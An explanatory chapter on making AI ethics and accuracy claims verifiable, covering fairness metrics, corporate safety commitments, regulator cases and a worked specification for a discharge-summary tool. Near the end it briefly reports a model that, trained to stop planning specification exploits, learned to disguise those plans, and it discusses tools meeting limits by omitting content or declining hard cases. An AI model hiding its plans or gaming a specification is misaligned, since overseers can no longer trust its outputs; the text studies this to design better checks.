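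JSP 936 and Directive 3000.09 are each a ministry's instructions to its own personnel. A civilian harmed by a faulty system has no claim under either, and a supplier is bound by them only through its contract. For a company that sells AI to the armed forces, the promises in that contract and its annexes may be its strictest duties.

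## Turning an ethics statement into a claim that can be checked

Many organisations publish promises that no law or contract requires, such as a page of principles or a sentence like "our AI is safe, fair and reliable". Nobody can verify that sentence as it stands, because it is unclear which result would show it to be false.

The word "reliable" doesn't specify the operating conditions or define failure, and any reliability claim needs both. For "safe", researchers have published benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five of them and reports that a model's score depended on the test protocol, and that changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the set of prompts did. The benchmarks were valid for concrete harms but largely failed for categories that depend on values or context. A company's safety score is therefore checkable only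 if the company also states the scoring method.

"Fair" has several precise meanings, and they can conflict. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 500 would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so its error rates are identical. But it approves 760 people from group A and only 550 from group B. Of those approved, about 5% default in group A and 18% in group B. A rejected applicant from group B can call the model unfair because the approval rates differ, even though the lender can call it fair because the error rates match. Because the groups repay at different rates, the lender cannot equalise the error rates, approval rates and default rates all at once unless it approves nobody.

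### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, and reviewers noticed that many resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) compared the two fields on four points and argued that principles help doctors only because medicine has things that AI development lacks.

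The first is a common aim. Doctors broadly agree that their job is to promote the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Developers in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders, and the company may not want what users or affected people want.

Medicine also has a long professional history, in which serious failures led to specific rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in US research such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition that defines what a good developer does.

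Mittelstadt's third point is that AI developers have no proven way to turn principles into rules for particular cases. In medicine, ethics committees, licensing boards and hospital policies do this, so doctors rarely have to reason from the principles themselves. Agreeing on a principle also does not justify the rule derived from it, and Mittelstadt holds that each stage of the translation needs its own justification. People who agree that lending should be fair may still reject a lender's decision to measure fairness by equal error rates.

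Finally, a doctor can lose their licence or face a malpractice claim. The main professional societies for computing can expel a member, but the member can keep working because programmers generally don't need a licence. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of one of these societies, the ACM, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis of codes of conduct in general, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

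The EU's AI Act will supply some of the legal accountability that Mittelstadt found missing in his comparison. His point about method still holds, because a provider that the Act requires to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy still has to work out what that means for its own product.

### Sifakis on missing definitions

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatic verification, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that there are enough principles, but that they lack precise operational definitions and matching standards. An organisation that promises fairness must state which notion of fairness it means, for whom and in what circumstances. If it promises accountability, it must identify who answers for which decisions, and how.

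Sifakis also explains why some definitions will remain disputed. A machine can check whether a temperature is below 24 degrees. Checking that Paris is the capital of France requires someone to interpret the question, but an external source can settle it. Whether an answer is biased or appropriate can depend on the values of the person judging it. This limits Sifakis's remedy, since an assessor may still have to decide what counts as an "appropriate tone" even after it has been defined. An organisation can still say who the assessors are, what instructions they follow and how often they agree.

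Sifakis thinks that many supposed ethical failures of AI are ordinary technical ones. A privacy breach is a security failure, for example, and a car that does not recognise an oncoming truck has failed a safety requirement. If he is right, an organisation can turn much of its ethics statement into requirements that engineers already know how to test. He adds that nobody can show from behaviour alone that a system respects norms, because respecting them depends on what the system knows and how it reasons. An organisation can avoid that problem by promising an outcome, such as that its tool will not show one patient's record to another patient, instead of promising that the tool respects privacy.

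### Two replies

Principles are a useful starting point for rules even before anyone can test them, but they are not a guarantee. Mittelstadt and Sifakis both accept that they help to focus public debate, and Sifakis adds that they influence regulation. For example, the AI Act's preamble refers to seven principles from ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. One of them was technical robustness and safety, and robustness is now a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

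Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) argue in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people work out what responsibility requires while dealing with particular data, users and technical limits. They object to critics' use of the word "gap" because it suggests that developers begin with settled principles and then fail to apply them. They interviewed 14 people who build or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone shares the ethical purpose. The interviewees still noticed and acted on different problems, depending on their profession and institution.

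On this view, many of the ethical choices look like technical ones. Developers may treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, although the same features appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. That choice partly determines who comes under suspicion. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot show how common this is elsewhere, but the lender's choice between error rates and approval rates is similar. An organisation should therefore expect to revise its definitions as it learns. Each claim needs a date and a version number so that buyers still know what the organisation is promising today.

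### Which promises companies have kept

AI companies now tend to word their promises in terms of safety. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) found the word "ethics" or a variant in only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website from 2015 to mid-2025. "Safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Researchers have since tried to check whether companies keep such promises.

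At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. This promise was easy to check because it required a published document. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty failed to publish one.

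Most promises are vaguer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the White House from 2023 onwards. They first had to convert the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, a company counted as having "empowered" its trust and safety team if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed this indicator. The average score across all the indicators was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

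Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero may therefore mean that a company did not disclose what it does, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures private. Some high scores are also misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on watermarking. The paper gives the average score for weight security as 17% in one place and 23% in another.

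The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of their 480 decisions. Two people deciding by coin flip would agree on about 50%. So even after the conversion, careful readers often disagreed about whether a company had kept its promise. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it impossible to tell whether a company had kept its word. The criteria are deliberately ambitious, and the scores measure only what the companies wrote, so a careful company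 that writes little would do badly. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses what companies do as well as what they write. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are partly a matter of opinion, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and the institute could not verify the companies' own statements. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if they came close to danger thresholds. This finding is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old text with the new.

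*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks still grew.

Zhu then checked whether each company's own account of a revision identified what had changed. Where such accounts existed, they failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general type of commitment is enough. In one revision, Google DeepMind removed the example "2x" from a threshold for how far AI accelerates research, while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

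AI models did much of Zhu's coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu's final codes about whether a company had announced a change fully or partly, so the 64% figure is less certain than the finding that most changes were weakenings.

### Two accuracy claims that met a regulator

A regulator can challenge a number more easily than a principle. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a product that drafts clinical summaries, much like the illustrative discharge tool. According to Kelley Drye's law-firm post *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) The Texas Attorney General found the figure "likely inaccurate" and alleged that Pieces may have broken the state's law on deceptive trade practices.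 That law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024).

The two sides settled in September 2024 without a fine. Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces can ask to end it after one. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. No court examined the evidence, so the case does not establish the true rate.

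It does show why a metric's definition matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the advertised rate was per summary, fewer than 54 of those 5.4 million would contain a severe hallucination. If it was per stated fact, and each summary contained 50 facts, there could be almost 2,700 severe hallucinations. A buyer would also need to know who decides what counts as "severe".

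The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, challenged a claim with a different flaw. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned only on academic writing, although Workado had said that it used a wider range, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The 98% figure might be true of academic abstracts, but Workado's customers wanted to check other kinds of text, and in independent tests on general text the tool was right 53% of the time, little better than chance. Workado settled, and the order, which the FTC made final that August, bars it from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence.

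The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices, and the FTC has long interpreted this to mean that an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. An advertiser that guesses a figure can therefore break the law even if later tests prove the guess right.

US law is much more tolerant of vague praise. The FTC generally does not pursue "puffery", meaning boasts that no reasonable buyer would take literally. A company that advertises "AI you can trust" therefore runs less legal risk than one that publishes an error rate. Companies have a similar reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. If a developer has promised only to "consider" a pause, a violation is hard to prove. Organisations are unlikely to make their promises precise unless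 buyers insist or a law requires it, as the AI Act will for the accuracy of high-risk systems.

### One conversion, step by step

Suppose the provider of the example discharge tool says on its website that the tool is "fair to every patient". To make this a claim that can be checked, the provider first needs a *property*, something that would be observably different if the tool were unfair. Older patients usually take more medicines, so a tool that sometimes omits one could put them at greater risk. The property might be that the risk of a letter omitting a medicine is no higher than a stated limit in each age group, younger and older.

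This is only a small part of fairness. A patient who reads little English may not understand even a complete letter. Mittelstadt warns against oversimplifying ethical debates to make them computable, and the provider would be doing that if it tested for omissions but still advertised the tool as "fair". It should advertise the narrower claim instead.

Next comes the *measure*. Suppose the tool omits each medicine with a probability of one in 10,000, whatever the patient's age. If omissions are independent, the chance that a letter with *n* medicines lacks at least one is

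1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

This comes to about 0.3 letters per thousand for a younger patient with three medicines, and about 1.2 for an older patient with twelve. The tool's error rate per medicine is the same for both patients, but the older patient's letter is four times as likely to have a medicine missing. A single missing medicine can harm a patient, so the provider has good reason to measure errors per letter. It should ask doctors and older patients before it decides, because the choice is ethical as well as technical.

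The *threshold* could be one incomplete letter per thousand in each age group. An overall limit would not be enough, because if each group receives half the letters, the average is 0.75 per thousand, and the tool would pass although it fails older patients. The provider also should not promise only that the two rates will be equal, since it could achieve that by making younger patients' letters worse.

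The provider must then define the *population* of letters that the claim covers, which is where Workado went wrong. The provider might choose English-language letters for adults going home from general medical wards, drafted by one version of the tool. It should count errors before doctors correct the drafts, because otherwise the figure depends partly on how carefully the doctors read.

For *evidence*, pharmacists could compare a random sample of drafts from each age group with medicine lists they have compiled themselves. The sample must be large to check a limit as low as one per thousand. The provider should fix the sample size in advance and let the hospital inspect the results.

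The last step is the *consequence of failure*. Without one, the provider has published a statistic but has not said what it will do if the statistic is wrong. With all the steps complete, the illustrative claim might read:

> Version 4 of the tool omits a current medicine from no more than one in 1,000 English-language draft letters for adults going home from general medical wards. This limit applies separately to patients under 65 and to patients aged 65 or over. Pharmacists test the tool every year on random samples, and hospitals may inspect the results. If the tool exceeds the limit for either group, we will tell every hospital within five working days, switch the tool off for that group until it passes a new test, and refund the fees for the period. We will publish every change to this commitment, with the old wording beside the new.

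## Writing a specification that can be checked

A specification covers everything the provider promises about how the discharge tool behaves, not only the claim about omitted medicines. It needs nine parts: the intended purpose, the operating conditions, the classes of error, a measure and threshold for each class, the confidence required, limits for subgroups, behaviour outside the operating conditions, the human fallback, and the changes that void the specification.

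In the illustrative example, the tool drafts 200 discharge summaries a day. A severe error is one that could change a patient's treatment if nobody corrects it. The provider promises that no more than one draft in 10,000 will contain a severe error, and promises to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. At that limit, the hospital would get about seven such drafts a year.

A specification also rests on assumptions about the place where people will use the system. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) explains why these matter, using a formula from the software researchers Zave and Jackson:

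*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

*D* stands for the assumptions about the system's surroundings, *S* for the specification and *R* for what people need. The symbol ⊨ means that *R* must be true whenever *D* and *S* are. Suppose the family doctor needs a correct list of medicines (*R*), and the specification requires the draft to match the hospital record (*S*). The list will be correct only if the record is (*D*). If a hospital doctor stops a drug and forgets to record it, the tool can meet its specification and the family doctor will still get the wrong list. For each promise, the provider should therefore identify what must be true of the hospital and include it in the operating conditions.

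### Purpose and operating conditions

The statement of purpose should identify the document, its readers and the parts that the tool writes. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a study that used records from five London hospitals and limited the tool to two sections, the "clinical summary" and the "plan and requested actions". A provider that sets the same limits does not have to vouch for the list of medicines, which ordinary software can copy from the record.

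A specification usually lists operating conditions, such as "adults, general medical wards, records in English". *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a statistical description instead. In its example, a system must tell dogs from cats in Germany with 90% reliability, and a probabilistic model describes what those dogs and cats look like. A tester can then draw test cases from the model. For the discharge tool, the description might include the share of patients over 65 and the share of records with conflicting doses. Without these proportions, the provider could test mostly on patients who stayed one night and took two medicines.

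Such a description is only as good as the data behind it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. In each pair, doctors wrote one summary and GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote the other. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients in the week studied, but only 300 had a finalised letter from a doctor. The study could not establish whether those 300 patients were typical.

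### Errors, measures and confidence

The provider has to count severe errors directly, because it cannot estimate them from the total number of errors. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check 450 notes that a language model had written from consultation transcripts. Most of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes software of this kind. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. By that definition, 84 of the 191 hallucinations were major (44%), but only 286 of the 1,712 omissions (17%). *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that when a Japanese hospital applied the same definition to its rehabilitation summaries, 10 of 19 hallucinations were major.

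The measure must also state what it counts. *CARE* (2026), a paper on controlling errors in medical summaries, contrasts hallucination rates of 1–2% in the work of Asgari and colleagues with a rate of 42% in a study of emergency department summaries. The low figure is a share of sentences, and the high one is a share of summaries with at least one hallucination. The 450 notes had about 29 sentences each, and 1.47% of the sentences contained a hallucination. If these were spread at random, the share of notes with at least one would be

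1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%.

Hallucinations probably cluster in some notes, so the true share may be lower. Still, much of the gap between the two studies may come from their using different units.

Different errors can need different measures. *CARE* limits the chance that a summary contains any hallucinated sentence that the software has not flagged for the doctor, so a single unflagged hallucination makes the whole summary count as a failure. For omissions, it limits the average fraction of missing content that the software fails to point out, so a tool that overlooks one of ten omissions can still meet the limit.

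The 95% confidence requirement means that a tool whose true error rate is above the limit should have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. Finding no severe errors in a small sample is not enough to meet it. If one draft in 1,000 contained a severe error, ten times the limit, reviewers who checked 1,000 drafts would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. To support the illustrative limit, they would have to check about 30,000 drafts and find no severe errors.

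As with omitted medicines, an overall rate can hide poor results for some patients. In the study by Mehri and colleagues, the AI summaries had a median correctness score of 5 out of 5 in every department analysed, but scores in neurology went as low as 2. The problem is harder for small groups. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test set can have the right proportions by sex and by ethnicity and still misrepresent black women. The provider of the discharge tool cannot check 30,000 drafts for every combination of age, sex, ethnicity and ward. It should choose the groups for which errors are most likely or most harmful, and state that it has not shown that the tool meets the limit for the others.

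### Where the promise stops

The specification must state what the tool does with a patient outside the operating conditions. For example, the tool might decline to draft a letter for a child and tell the doctor why. It can do this only if it detects the case, so the provider should set a limit on how often it may miss one. Software can easily check a patient's age, but it may not detect that a page of the record is missing.

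When the tool declines to write a letter, or someone switches it off, the hospital needs a person to take over. This is usually a doctor, who needs time and skill to write the letter. Mehri and colleagues warn that junior doctors may get less practice at writing summaries once a tool does it for them. A fallback that works at first may therefore fail some years later, unless the hospital has its doctors write some letters without the tool.

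Finally, the specification should list the changes after which the old test results no longer support its figures. Small changes can have large effects. When Asgari and colleagues added a step in which the model extracted the facts from a transcript before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an earlier configuration on the same 25 transcripts. The list should include changes to the model, its instructions, its settings and its data sources. A deployer may control none of these. At the Dutch hospital, the supplier of the records software chose and maintained the model, and the researchers could not replace it. A hospital in that position needs a contract that obliges the supplier to announce changes in advance.

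### Four ways to set a threshold

A provider can set its threshold by comparing the system with people or with the best available system, by reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, or by adopting an absolute limit, but each method omits some relevant considerations.

Whether an AI system does as well as people depends on which errors the provider counts. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Doctors made 1.38 errors per record on average, GPT-5.1 made 2.31 and a DeepSeek model made 2.56. But the rates of fabrication did not differ significantly, and omissions accounted for about four-fifths of the gap between each model and the doctors. Under the rule "no worse than doctors", both models would pass on fabrications and fail on omissions. Good figures on human error are also scarce. Asgari and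 colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average, but it comes from a study that did not assess the danger to patients, so it cannot be used to work out how many severe errors doctors make.

Comparing a system with its best competitor doesn't show whether the competitor is good enough, and the comparison is valid only if someone has measured both in the same way. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries written by language models, gives published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, so a provider almost anywhere in that range could find a competitor with a higher rate.

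Teichmann interprets the AI Act as containing the industrial safety principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. Applying this principle produces a list of precautions but no error rate. It can also hide the figures behind the decision, because someone has to put a value on harm to a patient, and the company that pays for the precautions usually estimates their cost. To set a checkable threshold, the provider can measure the error rate with all the justified precautions in place and declare that rate as its limit.

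An absolute limit is the easiest to check. Sifakis gives the example of safety-critical systems that are allowed to fail only about once in 100 million hours, and says that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee this. The number of failures such a limit allows depends on how much the system is used. A limit of one failure in 10,000 drafts means about seven failures a year in one hospital, but over 700 a year across a hundred hospitals of the same size.

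An absolute limit may also be far stricter than anything a provider has achieved. In one of the improved configurations that Asgari and colleagues tested, doctors still found 11 major errors in 25 notes. The illustrative limit is over 4,000 times lower than that rate, though newer models may do much better. A provider should have strong evidence of its own before signing such a promise.

### What "appropriate" accuracy means

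Article 15 of the AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but does not specify which of these methods to use, and the European standard meant to explain the requirement was still a draft in early 2026. The European Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, which covers more than the share of correct answers. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a connected car, where speed is part of accuracy because a slow answer can cause harm.

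Schnurr proposes a general rule that an AI system should be at least as accurate as the average person who does the task or the conventional software commonly used for it, whichever is more accurate. If other AI systems have become the state of the art, they count too, but only once their level of accuracy has been established for a reasonable time. Otherwise, one exceptional product could immediately make all its competitors unlawful. A less accurate system could stay on the market if its provider proved that its benefits to society outweighed the added risk. If nobody can measure accuracy, or the task is new, authorities would decide case by case whether the system is accurate enough to avoid putting its users at risk.

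Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that before setting a threshold, the provider must choose the metrics, decide how to balance them and select the data on which to measure them. They discuss an app that claimed to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could be about as accurate in the general population. Even a sensible metric involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one cancer.

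This is a serious difficulty for Schnurr's rule, because a provider that chooses the metric can often get the result it wants. In the poisoning study, a provider could choose fabrications as the metric and claim that its system matches doctors. Schnurr partly anticipates this problem and wants metrics to be based on the risks, with separate standards for each sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that standards will settle such questions, because standards bodies usually avoid value judgements. They expect providers to make these choices at first, and enforcement authorities to make them later.

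The two papers also disagree about the human benchmark. Schnurr concludes that an AI system only has to match people and need not beat them to make up for risks such as its opacity. For Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the benchmark depends on the system's role. A melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists' check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner could be less accurate. Schnurr's rule is easier to enforce, but the role-based test better fits the Act, which ties accuracy to the system's intended purpose. The role-based test also suggests that the discharge tool needs a stricter limit if doctors sign its drafts without reading them. Whichever test a provider uses, its technical documentation must list and justify its metrics.

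### Who decides whether an output is correct

Someone still has to judge each draft. Sifakis calls a system "technical" if a mathematical condition on its inputs and outputs determines whether an output is correct. A chess program is technical, and so is a controller that turns a measured distance into a speed. Language models are "non-technical" because a person has to interpret what they write.

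Sifakis applies the distinction to whole systems, but a specification can apply it to parts of a single output. Software can compare the patient's age, the doses and the date of the next appointment with the record. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* examined 25 summaries in German and found that the model got the patient's age wrong in a third of them. The researchers' remedy was to have ordinary software calculate the age before the model starts writing. A doctor has to judge whether a letter adequately explains why the hospital stopped a blood thinner. A provider should make as much of the letter as possible checkable by software.

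For the rest, the specification should name the assessors, state what they may see and explain how they settle disagreements. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors compare each sentence with the transcript, and a clinician with over 20 years' experience decided when they disagreed. The reviewers in the Dutch study saw only the summaries, not the full record. They agreed closely and reported no hallucinations. Nobody can recognise a plausible invented dose without the record, so this result is weak evidence that the summaries contained no hallucinations.

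Developers can make such judgements repeatable. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes an "executable specification" made up of reference cases, a scoring guide and rules for thresholds. The developer runs it throughout the system's life. This saves reviewers' time, but a mistake in a reference case becomes a mistaken requirement, so doctors should review the cases before the provider relies on them.

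### The discharge tool's specification

A first version of the illustrative specification might look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The tool drafts discharge summaries for hospital doctors to correct and sign. Family doctors use them to continue treatment. |
| Operating conditions | Adults leaving general medical wards; records in English; a pharmacist has confirmed the medicine list; the mix of patients matches the annex. |
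| Classes of error | Severe: a false statement that could change treatment if nobody corrects it. Minor: any other false statement. Omitted medicine: any current medicine missing from the draft. |
| Measure and threshold | Share of drafts with at least one such error, before a doctor edits them. Severe: 1 in 10,000. Minor: 1 in 20. Omitted medicine: 1 in 1,000. |
| Confidence | Tests must rule out a rate above each limit with 95% confidence. Two doctors check each sampled draft against the full record, and a senior doctor settles disagreements. |
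| Subgroups | The limits apply separately to patients under 65 and to patients aged 65 or over. |
| Outside the conditions | The tool produces no draft if the patient falls outside the conditions or the record is unclear, and it states the reason. |
| Human fallback | A doctor writes the summary the same day. Every ward doctor writes at least two summaries a month unaided. |
| Changes that void it | A new model, instruction, setting or data source, or a mix of patients that no longer matches the annex. |

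The tool could meet this specification by writing less. Severe errors include only false statements, so a draft that leaves out an urgent blood test contains no severe error. This is a realistic danger. In the Dutch study, the AI summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' summaries 204, and the reviewers rated the two about equally correct but the AI summaries less complete. Of the 20 least complete AI summaries, nine lacked the management plan. The provider can repair the definition:

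> A severe error is a false statement, or the omission of a required item, that could change treatment if nobody corrects it. The required items are diagnoses; medicines started, stopped or continued; the reasons for each change; outstanding tests; and follow-up.

A missing blood thinner would now count against the limit of one in 10,000, while a missing skin cream would count only against the looser limit for medicines.

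The tool could also meet the limits by declining the difficult patients. Suppose ten of the 200 patients each day have long, confusing records that produce most of the severe errors. If the tool calls those records "unclear", its error rate falls without any improvement in its drafts, and doctors have to write the ten hardest letters themselves. A study can create the same gap by accident: Mehri and colleagues left out six cases in which the tool had failed to produce a summary. The repair is to count what the tool declines:

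> In each age group, the tool must produce a draft for at least 98% of patients within the operating conditions. The provider reports every refusal and the reason for it. A refusal without a valid reason counts as a minor error.

The specification surely has more loopholes. Song and colleagues recommend having people or software look for ways to satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. Training the system not to exploit loopholes is less dependable. They cite a case in which a developer trained a model to stop planning such exploits, and the model learned to disguise its plans instead.

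### Conflicting measures

Fixing one loophole can create another problem. If omissions count as severe errors, the tool can most safely avoid them by writing a very long draft, in which the family doctor may overlook the change that matters. The specification therefore also needs a limit on length, although a shorter draft is more likely to leave something out.

Adding up the scores does not resolve the conflict between completeness and conciseness. In the Dutch study, the AI and the doctors had the same median total of 14 out of 15, although the AI summaries were less complete and more concise. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues criticise combined metrics in general because a reader cannot easily tell which low score the others have offset. With separate thresholds, the provider has to show its priorities. It might require every draft to include all the items on the required list, and allow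 more than 250 words only when those items do not fit in fewer. Family doctors should have a say in these priorities, since they have to read the summaries.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its developer cannot derive the other eight parts from one. Sifakis points out that even a small change of wording can alter what a request means. A developer can publish results on a set of reference cases, but these cases do not cover the requests that users will make.

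The developer can still specify things that the model must never do in any use, such as revealing one customer's data to another. Other prohibitions are harder to write because, as Song and colleagues note, users can split some harmful tasks into steps that are each harmless. A rule that judges one request at a time would allow every step. Song and colleagues also think disagreement about how AI should behave cannot be eliminated, and suggest borrowing accepted procedures such as voting. A developer could then specify who votes, on which questions and how often, and an outsider could check whether the developer followed that procedure.

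## Testing before release, and how much is enough

The illustrative specification allows a severe error in no more than one draft in 10,000, and the provider must show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit. A short calculation gives the number of drafts that doctors must check to show this.

### The size of the test

Suppose every draft has the same probability *p* of containing a severe error, and an error in one draft makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each draft is free of severe errors with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* drafts are all free of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tool whose error rate is at the limit should rarely get through the test by luck. If *C* is the required confidence, the provider needs

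(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the smallest sufficient test:

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

With *C* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.0001, *n* is 29,956. At 200 summaries a day, this is about 150 days of output without a severe error. At 95% confidence, *n* is approximately 3/*p*. The looser limits in the specification require far fewer clean drafts. The limit of one in 1,000 for omitted medicines requires 2,995, and the limit of one in 20 for minor errors requires 59. A limit of one in 100,000, the rate that Pieces advertised for its hospital summaries, would require 299,572, or more than four years of the hospital's output.

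One severe error is enough to fail this test. A provider that wants to allow for one needs a larger sample, in which a tool at the limit would rarely make as few as one error:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*.

A test that allows one error takes about 47,400 drafts. Before testing starts, the provider has to choose between this test and the one that allows no errors. If it plans for no errors, finds one, and then extends the test to 47,400 drafts, a tool whose error rate is exactly at the limit has two ways to pass. It will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

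Good tools can fail these tests too. A tool that makes a severe error in one draft in 20,000, half the promised rate, would fail the error-free test 78% of the time. A tool with a tenth of the promised rate would still fail 26% of the time, or about 8% if the provider had planned for one error. A provider should therefore promise a limit well above the error rate it expects.

The specification applies the limit separately to patients under 65 and to older patients, which doubles the number of drafts needed to almost 60,000. The provider can avoid waiting for new patients by running the tool on old records, but doctors still have to read the drafts. If two doctors spend ten minutes each on every draft, the reading takes about 20,000 hours, roughly a year's work for twelve doctors.

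### Conditions behind the formula

The formula holds only if the reviewers notice every severe error. If they catch 80% of them, a tool at the limit will appear to have a severe-error rate of 0.8*p*, and the test needs about 37,400 error-free drafts instead of 29,956. The provider can estimate the reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors in some drafts. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the true catch rate could be lower than this estimate.

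Errors can also come in clusters. Suppose a hospital laboratory changes the layout of its reports for one week, and the tool misreads all of them. A provider that tested 150 consecutive days but missed that week would find no errors. Drawing drafts at random from a whole year is safer, although no sample can include a layout the laboratory has not yet introduced.

The tool must also stay the same throughout the test. A provider that fixes a severe error has a different tool and should start counting again from zero. Developers sometimes hope to avoid restarting by tracking how quickly a system improves as they fix it and projecting the trend forwards. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this method suits only modest targets. In its data from a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the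 average time between failures less than four times as long. Testers find the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults take longer to appear and removing them improves the system less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can rule that out.

### Where testing runs out

A lower permitted failure rate requires a longer test, and for some systems the test becomes impossible. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars kill no more often than that, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so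 showing the same for injuries would take about four million miles without one.

These are minimum distances, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. A developer that wanted to measure the death rate to within 20% would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. The task also gets harder as cars get safer, since there are fewer failures to count.

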